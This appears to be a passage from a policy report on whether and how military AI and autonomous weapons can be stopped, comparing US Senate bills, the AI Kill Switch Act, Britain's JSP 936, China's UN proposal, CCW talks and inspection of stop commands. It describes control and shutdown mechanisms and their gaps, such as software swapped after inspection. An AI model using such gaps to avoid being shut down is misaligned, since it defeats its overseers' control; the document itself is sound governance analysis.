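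### Firmer wording in two other bills

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), or HALO Act, on 8 June. Neither seems to have shaped the committee's text as much as the other two did.

| | Coons-Reed | Kelly | Gillibrand | Schiff |
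|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Operators can disengage or deactivate | Commanders or operators can intervene or terminate | An accountable decision-maker can pause, override, deactivate or terminate | Operators can terminate and disable all functions |
| Main limit on that power | Many defensive weapons exempt | Both qualifiers | "As appropriate to the application" | None in the clause |
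| Lost or jammed link | No specific rule | Manual control, with both qualifiers | Fallback procedures | No new targets |
| Reporting faults | Annual report to Congress | Repository, including near misses | Suppliers report within 72 hours or seven days | Repository run by the chief tester |

Gillibrand's bill covers software that recommends targets, so it would apply to Maven. Before deploying such a system, the Pentagon would have to write down how to turn it off and "the circumstances requiring such actions". Officials would therefore have to decide in advance when to stop a system, whereas the other three bills concentrate on whether people can stop one. For Maven, one such circumstance might be that many records in a database had gone unchecked for years.

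Gillibrand's bill also requires an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, for each high-risk use of AI, with the "practical ability" to end that use. It comes closer than the other bills to naming someone who could suspend a type of system everywhere.

The bill's deadlines for suppliers are less useful in an emergency. A company would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or poisoned training data, and seven days to report dangerous model behaviour. If an engineer discovered that an artillery tool was failing to detect friendly troops, the company could legally leave soldiers unaware of the fault for most of a week.

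Schiff's bill would restore and extend the 2012 rule on lost communications. If an unmanned vehicle's link degraded or failed, its weapons could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. This would close the gap in the directive that lets a drone boat choose targets in its own defence without a working link to its supervisor. It would also let an enemy stop the boat from firing on new attackers by jamming its link.

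Schiff's bill would require a "designated commander" to review attacks on targets outside the original authorisation. It defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, who could be a general responsible for a whole region. Review at that level might be worth the delay for a planned strike, but the general would probably be too far away and too busy to review urgent requests from individual units.

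### A repository for failures and near misses

Kelly's bill would make units report malfunctions, odd behaviour and any case in which a system picked a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. This requirement would have covered the false missile tracks that Patriot batteries in Jordan and Kuwait displayed in 2003 before the F/A-18 was lost. The Pentagon would have to look for trends in the reports and share "appropriate findings" across the department.

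Pooling reports can reveal a fault much sooner. Suppose ten units use the same system, each sees a particular fault once every 20 days on average, and an analyst needs two reports to suspect a pattern. The analyst would wait about 40 days with reports from one unit, but only about four days with reports from all ten. If each report took a month to arrive, the pooled wait would rise to about 34 days, and most of the benefit would disappear. Kelly's bill sets no deadline for sending reports or sharing the findings, and it does not require anyone to suspend a system when the reports show that it is dangerous.

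Under the bill, the Pentagon would copy aviation safety reporting where practicable. In the American civil system, NASA collects reports and removes names, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Both practices encourage honesty. Kelly's bill would protect operators who raise concerns from reprisal, but would leave the Secretary of Defense in charge of the repository. Schiff's bill would give it to the chief operational tester, who is more independent of the people buying the weapons. However, the tester's office has lost about half its staff, and the bill's description of the repository does not mention near misses.

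### The House text and the December compromise

The House passed its own bill, which began as *H. R. 8800* (2026), by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The version its armed services committee approved in June included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and an update of policy on autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon would have to consider many of the issues in the Senate text when making the update, but would have more discretion than the Senate text allows. President Trump had already ordered an update of the directive, so the House instruction would add little unless Congress also specified what the new version must contain.

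Senators withdrew a motion to start debating their bill on 23 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. The stop rules had therefore had only a committee's approval for at least four months, which gave the Senate's negotiators less to bargain with.

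The compromise is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, named after the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. The text dated 8 December had no bill number yet, and neither chamber had voted on it.

Judging by their headings, the sections on buying and research contain neither the Senate's general rules on stopping weapons nor an incident repository. Section 217 creates a "test and evaluation repository", but the House Armed Services Committee described the same proposal in an earlier draft as a register of test facilities. It is unclear whether the Senate's rules survived elsewhere, because both chambers also put AI provisions in later parts of their bills. Negotiators could also have replaced the rules with a request for a report in the explanatory statement that accompanies the bill.

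Section 226, "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", survived and covers the same class of craft as the boats that stalled and collided in 2025. It is unclear from the heading whether the requirements concern how long a vessel must operate without people or how people keep control of it. If Congress wants vessels to operate alone for longer, their lost-link behaviour becomes more important, because a crew will more often be out of contact when something fails. A useful requirement would be a test in which a person on a nearby boat has to stop the vessel without help from its operator, which the towboat captain in June 2025 had no way to do.

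### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that develop AI to shut down or throttle a dangerous model if the government ordered it. A company could comply quickly only if it had already built and tested the necessary controls.

The effect of a shutdown order on the military would depend on where the model runs. If a unit uses a model on the company's servers, a shutdown would cut off the unit along with everyone else. If the model runs on a classified network, as Claude did, the company cannot access it to shut it down. Threatening the company with a penalty would not change this, so the order would also have to go to the Pentagon or its cloud provider. If the military has downloaded a model that anyone can copy, the developer may not know that the military uses it.

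Throttling a model could sometimes leave military users unaffected. If they account for 2% of the model's traffic and the company cuts capacity to 10% of its normal level, it could still serve all of them, provided it could identify and prioritize them. This would make sense if the danger came from members of the public misusing the model, but not if the model itself were breaking into other systems, since the copies serving the military might do the same.

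The June memorandum says suppliers must not be able to disable AI the military depends on. On the White House's own reading, this rule would allow a shutdown that the government ordered under the act, because the government would know about it and approve it. The act's requirement that companies have a shutdown switch is harder to reconcile with the memorandum, which on its strictest reading forbids them to have one. If Congress passed the act without an exception for the military, the act would prevail, because a statute overrides a presidential memorandum.

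Congress could require the Pentagon to hold its own shutdown switch for military copies of a model. Simply exempting those copies from a shutdown would leave a dangerous model running where it might do the most harm. Under this requirement, whoever ordered a civilian shutdown would have to warn the Pentagon, and a named officer would have to decide within hours whether to stop the military copies too. The officer could keep a copy running if units needed it and it was isolated from other networks. This arrangement would also prevent a repeat of June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and might have cut off military users by accident.

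### Statute or discretion

The main argument for a statute is that it lasts, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without a vote. Coons and Reed also argue that oversight "is not a brake on adoption" because people will use AI with more confidence if they trust the rules. Another argument, in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), is that the public and allies worry about the country's legal and ethical exposure. Outside Congress, Rocco welcomed the draft on behalf of the advocacy group ARI in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final act.

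The Pentagon argues for discretion because weapons differ so much, which was also the official reason for leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague. A law requiring a person to approve every shot would be reasonable for a slow drone but disastrous for a missile battery under heavy attack. Kelly accepts part of this argument, since his bill expressly allows weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. A public law may also help an enemy work out when American weapons will stop.

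The argument that technology changes too fast for legislation is less convincing. Congress passes a defence act every year and could correct a bad rule in the next one, whereas the Pentagon took more than ten years to replace its 2012 directive.

A statute would also be hard to enforce. Judges are reluctant to supervise military operations, so Congress would mostly depend on hearings and its control of the budget. Kelly's certificate would have more force than a general duty to supervise because officials either have the certificate or do not.

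It would be best for the Pentagon to set technical limits, such as how many seconds an operator needs, and for Congress to decide who has to act and by when. Congress could, for example, write into law the one-day deadline for a named official to decide on a suspension, and require a written reason for keeping a faulty weapon in use.

The Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, where that official could be placed. The command would have a role in training, doctrine and the use of these systems through other commands. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that it would also have some authority over testing. The command could warn forces in every region about a faulty drone, which a regional commander cannot do. But its job would include getting more drones into service, so it might be slow to ground them. Congress could guard against that by letting the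 chief operational tester order a suspension too.

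## Shutdown in international rules and allied policy

Congress can bind only American forces, but allies fight beside them and often run the same software. Most international texts on military AI call for people to be able to stop a system but do not specify who must stop it or when. Britain's defence ministry orders its staff to take a system that is not working as it should out of use until someone has reviewed it. Twelve years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have produced draft wording on deactivation, but in November 2026 states failed to agree to negotiate a treaty that could make it binding.

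### Promises to keep an off switch

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. The State Department described it as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines" (MeriTalk, *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*). By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023), and later that month the number was 47 (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023). China and Russia have not endorsed it.

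The wording on deactivation became weaker between the February launch and the November endorsements. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the February version, under which states should build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That is almost word for word the American "governable" principle. The November version calls for appropriate safeguards and mentions deactivation only as an example of how a state might respond. A state whose munition had no off switch could say it had chosen another safeguard, such as a small fuel tank.

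In October 2021, NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including "governability". This principle calls for the ability to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when a system behaves in unintended ways. It is a political commitment that no court or inspector enforces.

Neither text settles who can shut down a system that several countries share. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for its operational headquarters. If Dutch analysts found that it was mislabelling bridges, the Netherlands could withdraw its own staff and data, but only the headquarters could turn the function off for everyone. Allies would benefit from agreeing on a shutdown procedure before a war.

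### Britain's rule on taking systems out of use

Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It is an internal order, not a law, so the ministry can change it without Parliament. It uses "must" for requirements that staff have to follow and "should" for good practice. It applies to image recognition, planning tools and language models for personnel work, so it would cover a British equivalent of Maven.

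The most important clause for shutdown applies when a system's risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring. Staff must then halt its deployment or development "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". A system in service that acts outside acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". The Pentagon's directive has no equivalent.

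The words "in a safe manner" allow for cases where switching a weapon off is dangerous. The US Army partially restricted Patriot after the loss of the Tornado in 2003, which might have satisfied such a rule but did not prevent the second shootdown. How well a duty to halt works depends on how accurately someone judges which functions share the fault.

JSP 936 also requires monitoring that would reveal faults. Staff must check, at an "appropriate" rate, that a system performs acceptably and that its surroundings still match the conditions it was tested for. Designers must limit the system's behaviour, which may mean restricting its place, time or function. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new, which should reveal whether retraining has made a model worse at, for example, recognising buses.

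Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that every one of that organisation's AI projects has proper safety and ethical checks. When developers hand a system over to the forces, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board also sends the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement backed by evidence. The UK Defence Journal reports that all the major organisations have now appointed their officers.

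| Question | The Pentagon's autonomy directive | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI does it cover? | Weapons with autonomous functions | Nearly all AI made or bought for defence |
| Who answers for it? | Senior officials, for weapons that need their approval | A named officer in each main organisation |
| When must a system stop? | No general rule | When it causes severe harm or leaves acceptable bounds |
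| Who orders the halt? | Not specified | Not specified |
| How do other units learn of a fault? | No procedure | No procedure in the public part |

The fourth row is a weakness. The senior officer is responsible for checks and for "setting the right culture", but JSP 936 does not give that officer an express power to ground a system, and it sets no deadline for anyone to do so. It also says that ethical risks may have to be traded against military effectiveness, and a commander reluctant to lose a tool could cite this. The "appropriate level" for a review is presumably the level that approved the system. For the two highest grades of risk, that means the second most senior civil servant or a minister, so troops under fire might wait a long time for a decision.

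Other safety rules may cover the reporting of faults. According to the AI Knowledge Tree, a training aid made with the ministry's research laboratory, JSP 936 has a second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, which is not public. The ministry describes the first part as an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools did not exist when it was published. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying it.

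Britain also depends on suppliers and governments it does not control. Under JSP 936, contracts "should consider" long-term access to data, algorithms and models, and staff should check whether foreign export controls could prevent them from operating or modifying a system. In June 2026 an American export-control order took two Anthropic models out of service for 19 days. British policy imposes a stronger duty to stop a system than anything in the June memorandum, but it offers less protection against someone else stopping it.

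### China's unacceptable weapon

China has proposed banning some autonomous weapons since 2018. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics, one of which is that nobody can terminate it once it has started. The paper appears to require all five, so a weapon that lacks any one of them, for example because it can be shut down, would not be banned.

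| Characteristic | How a designer could avoid it |
|---|---|
| It carries enough force to kill | Use a jammer or another non-lethal payload |
| No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task | Have an operator approve one step |
| Nobody can terminate it | Add a radio receiver, even one that is easy to jam |
| It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Give it any working target recognition |
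| It learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | Fix the model's weights before launch |

Hardly any real weapon has all five characteristics of the class China would ban. The Harpy attacks before its operator can intervene, but it looks only for radar signals and doesn't learn. Even an old-fashioned anti-personnel mine, which kills whoever steps on it without anyone directing it and can't be switched off by its owner, would be outside the class because it doesn't learn. A military would have little use for a weapon with all five characteristics, so China would give up almost nothing by banning it.

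The other half of the paper, which defines acceptable weapons, is much stricter. These weapons must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Read literally, this excludes the Harpy, every drone that continues its attack after losing its link, and perhaps an interceptor in its last second of flight. Such weapons fall into neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category, and China has not made clear what should happen to them. If China agreed to ban every weapon that people can't suspend at any time, its proposal would be among the most demanding at the talks. Under the current proposal, it can publicly support a ban while developing most of the weapons that worry other states.

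### The United Nations talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) works by consensus, so any state can block a text.

Under the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. They should also limit the types of targets it attacks, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it makes by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, for instance by learning during the mission.

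Because of the "and/or", a munition with no radio link would comply if it destroyed itself after an hour, even though nobody could call it off before then. This is a reasonable concession to weapons that must work under jamming, but only if the time limit is short enough and the search area small enough. The draft set no figures for either. It did require states to investigate, through internal procedures, incidents that might involve violations of the laws of war. That requirement would not cover a drone boat capsizing a towboat, and states would not have to tell each other about the incidents it did cover.

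By the summer of 2026, the group had a draft that many supporters of a treaty considered a good enough starting point. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, urged states in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep the draft's specific measures on human control and its requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable. In an early September statement, Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly recommended keeping the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon and the assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission.

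American and Russian diplomats reworked much of this text in the last 15 hours of talks, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. According to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, they also removed references to ethics and to people reviewing AI-identified targets before a strike. Each country had about ten lawyers working on the changes, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The accounts of these deletions do not mention the deactivation clause, so it may have survived in some form.

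The Post based its story on three informed people and on documents its reporters saw. If the story is right, the American position is odd, because the Pentagon's own directive, as Tan notes, contains provisions like those the diplomats deleted. Washington may have wanted to avoid committing internationally to things it already does. It may also have wanted to keep its options open while the Pentagon rewrites the directive, which would be more worrying.

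The group adopted its report on 4 September. Nearly 130 countries agreed to it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target and kill without an operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that in a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the parts that make up the "weapon" may change from one attack to the next. That would complicate any duty to deactivate the weapon. An officer who shut down one launcher might leave the faulty software able to pass the same target to another.

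States also disagree about what they accepted. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regrets that the report does not reflect all the progress made, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

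The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to do so. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how supporters gave up one term after another to win over the two opponents. At two on Saturday morning the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia rejected both terms, and they were removed by half past three. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

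Supporters could now negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, so that Russia could not veto a firm rule on shutdown. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too. It would mostly bind countries that buy autonomous weapons, though that might influence what manufacturers build for export.

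### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires an attack to be "cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, has special protection, or cannot be attacked without excessive harm to civilians. Britain, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to call off such attacks, where feasible, part of customary law, which binds every state.

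The rule covers attacks and does not mention equipment, so it is debatable whether a weapon must be technically able to stop. The best argument against such a requirement is that artillery shells cannot be recalled, yet no one considers them illegal for that reason. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty falls only on people with the "authority and practical possibility" to call off an attack. On this reading, a person who has no means of stopping a munition breaks no rule by failing to stop it.

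Under this argument, an army could escape the duty by leaving the radio out of a weapon. Another part of Article 57 makes that harder, because it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. If a commander could use a munition that can be recalled but picks one that cannot, that choice may be unlawful.

The important difference between the shell and the drone is probably flight time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute (an invented rate) that a target becomes unlawful, for example because a school bus stops beside it. For a shell in the air for 30 seconds, the chance is about 0.5%. For a munition that searches for an hour, it is 45%. Cutting the search to 30 minutes would reduce it to 26%, which helps but does not replace a recall order. So the law seems to imply that operators must be able to stop weapons that stay in the air a long time, unless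 their targets are very unlikely to change.

The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, would deal with part of the problem by limiting targets. These objects stay military, unlike a bus that may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. The restriction would not protect a crew that was trying to surrender. It appeared in earlier drafts of the group's text but not in the summer draft.

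The phrase "becomes apparent" also has to mean apparent to a person, since the laws of war place duties on people, not machines. If a drone's camera records a red cross on a roof but the drone sends no pictures back, nobody learns of it or has to act. A recall order is therefore of limited use without a display or alert that shows the operator when to send it. The drone could also break off its attack automatically when it detects the emblem, though an enemy might then paint red crosses on ammunition stores, which would be a war crime but hard to prevent.

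### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

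US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, when President Biden met Xi in November 2024, both governments stated in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

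Even if put in writing, "human control" would not necessarily include a way to stop a weapon, because an officer's approval of the launch could count as human control. The incident channel could be more useful if it reached people who can act. If an American drone boat lost its link and headed for a Chinese frigate five kilometres away at 40 knots, it would arrive in about four minutes, sooner than a call could get through two defence ministries. The channel could still keep the Chinese from treating the collision as an attack, but only if somebody answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

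### Could one state check another's weapons?

Governments can count missile silos from space, but they can't tell from a drone's appearance whether it will obey a stop command. The December draft did not provide for outside inspection and only encouraged states to share, voluntarily, how they review new weapons.

A host country could in principle demonstrate to inspectors that its vehicles obey a stop command. It would send the command itself, to avoid giving away its keys, and the inspectors would watch whether the vehicle stopped. If a navy had secretly disabled the control on 30 of its 300 boats, inspectors who tested 29 boats at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one with the control disabled. But the navy could load different software as soon as the inspectors left. Inspectors could record a hash of the approved program and compare it on later visits, but they would have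 to trust the host's computer to report accurately what it is running.

Hardware is easier to inspect. The convention's rules on mines, which the United States, Russia and China have all accepted, are a precedent for requiring weapons to stop working after a set time. At least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each also needs a backup that disables it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. These limits are binding, and engineers can test a sample of mines against them. A similar rule for loitering munitions could require a timer, separate from the main computer, that ends the flight after a fixed period. It would not let anyone recall the munition, but inspectors could open the casing and find the timer.

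The mine rules have no inspectors either, and states mostly rely on each other's annual reports. In a war, captured weapons provide better evidence. Ukrainian and Russian engineers take apart captured drones and can often tell whether one has a radio receiver or a self-destruct charge. But they learn this only after the weapon has been used, and they cannot tell from the wreckage whether the other side would have sent the order to stop.
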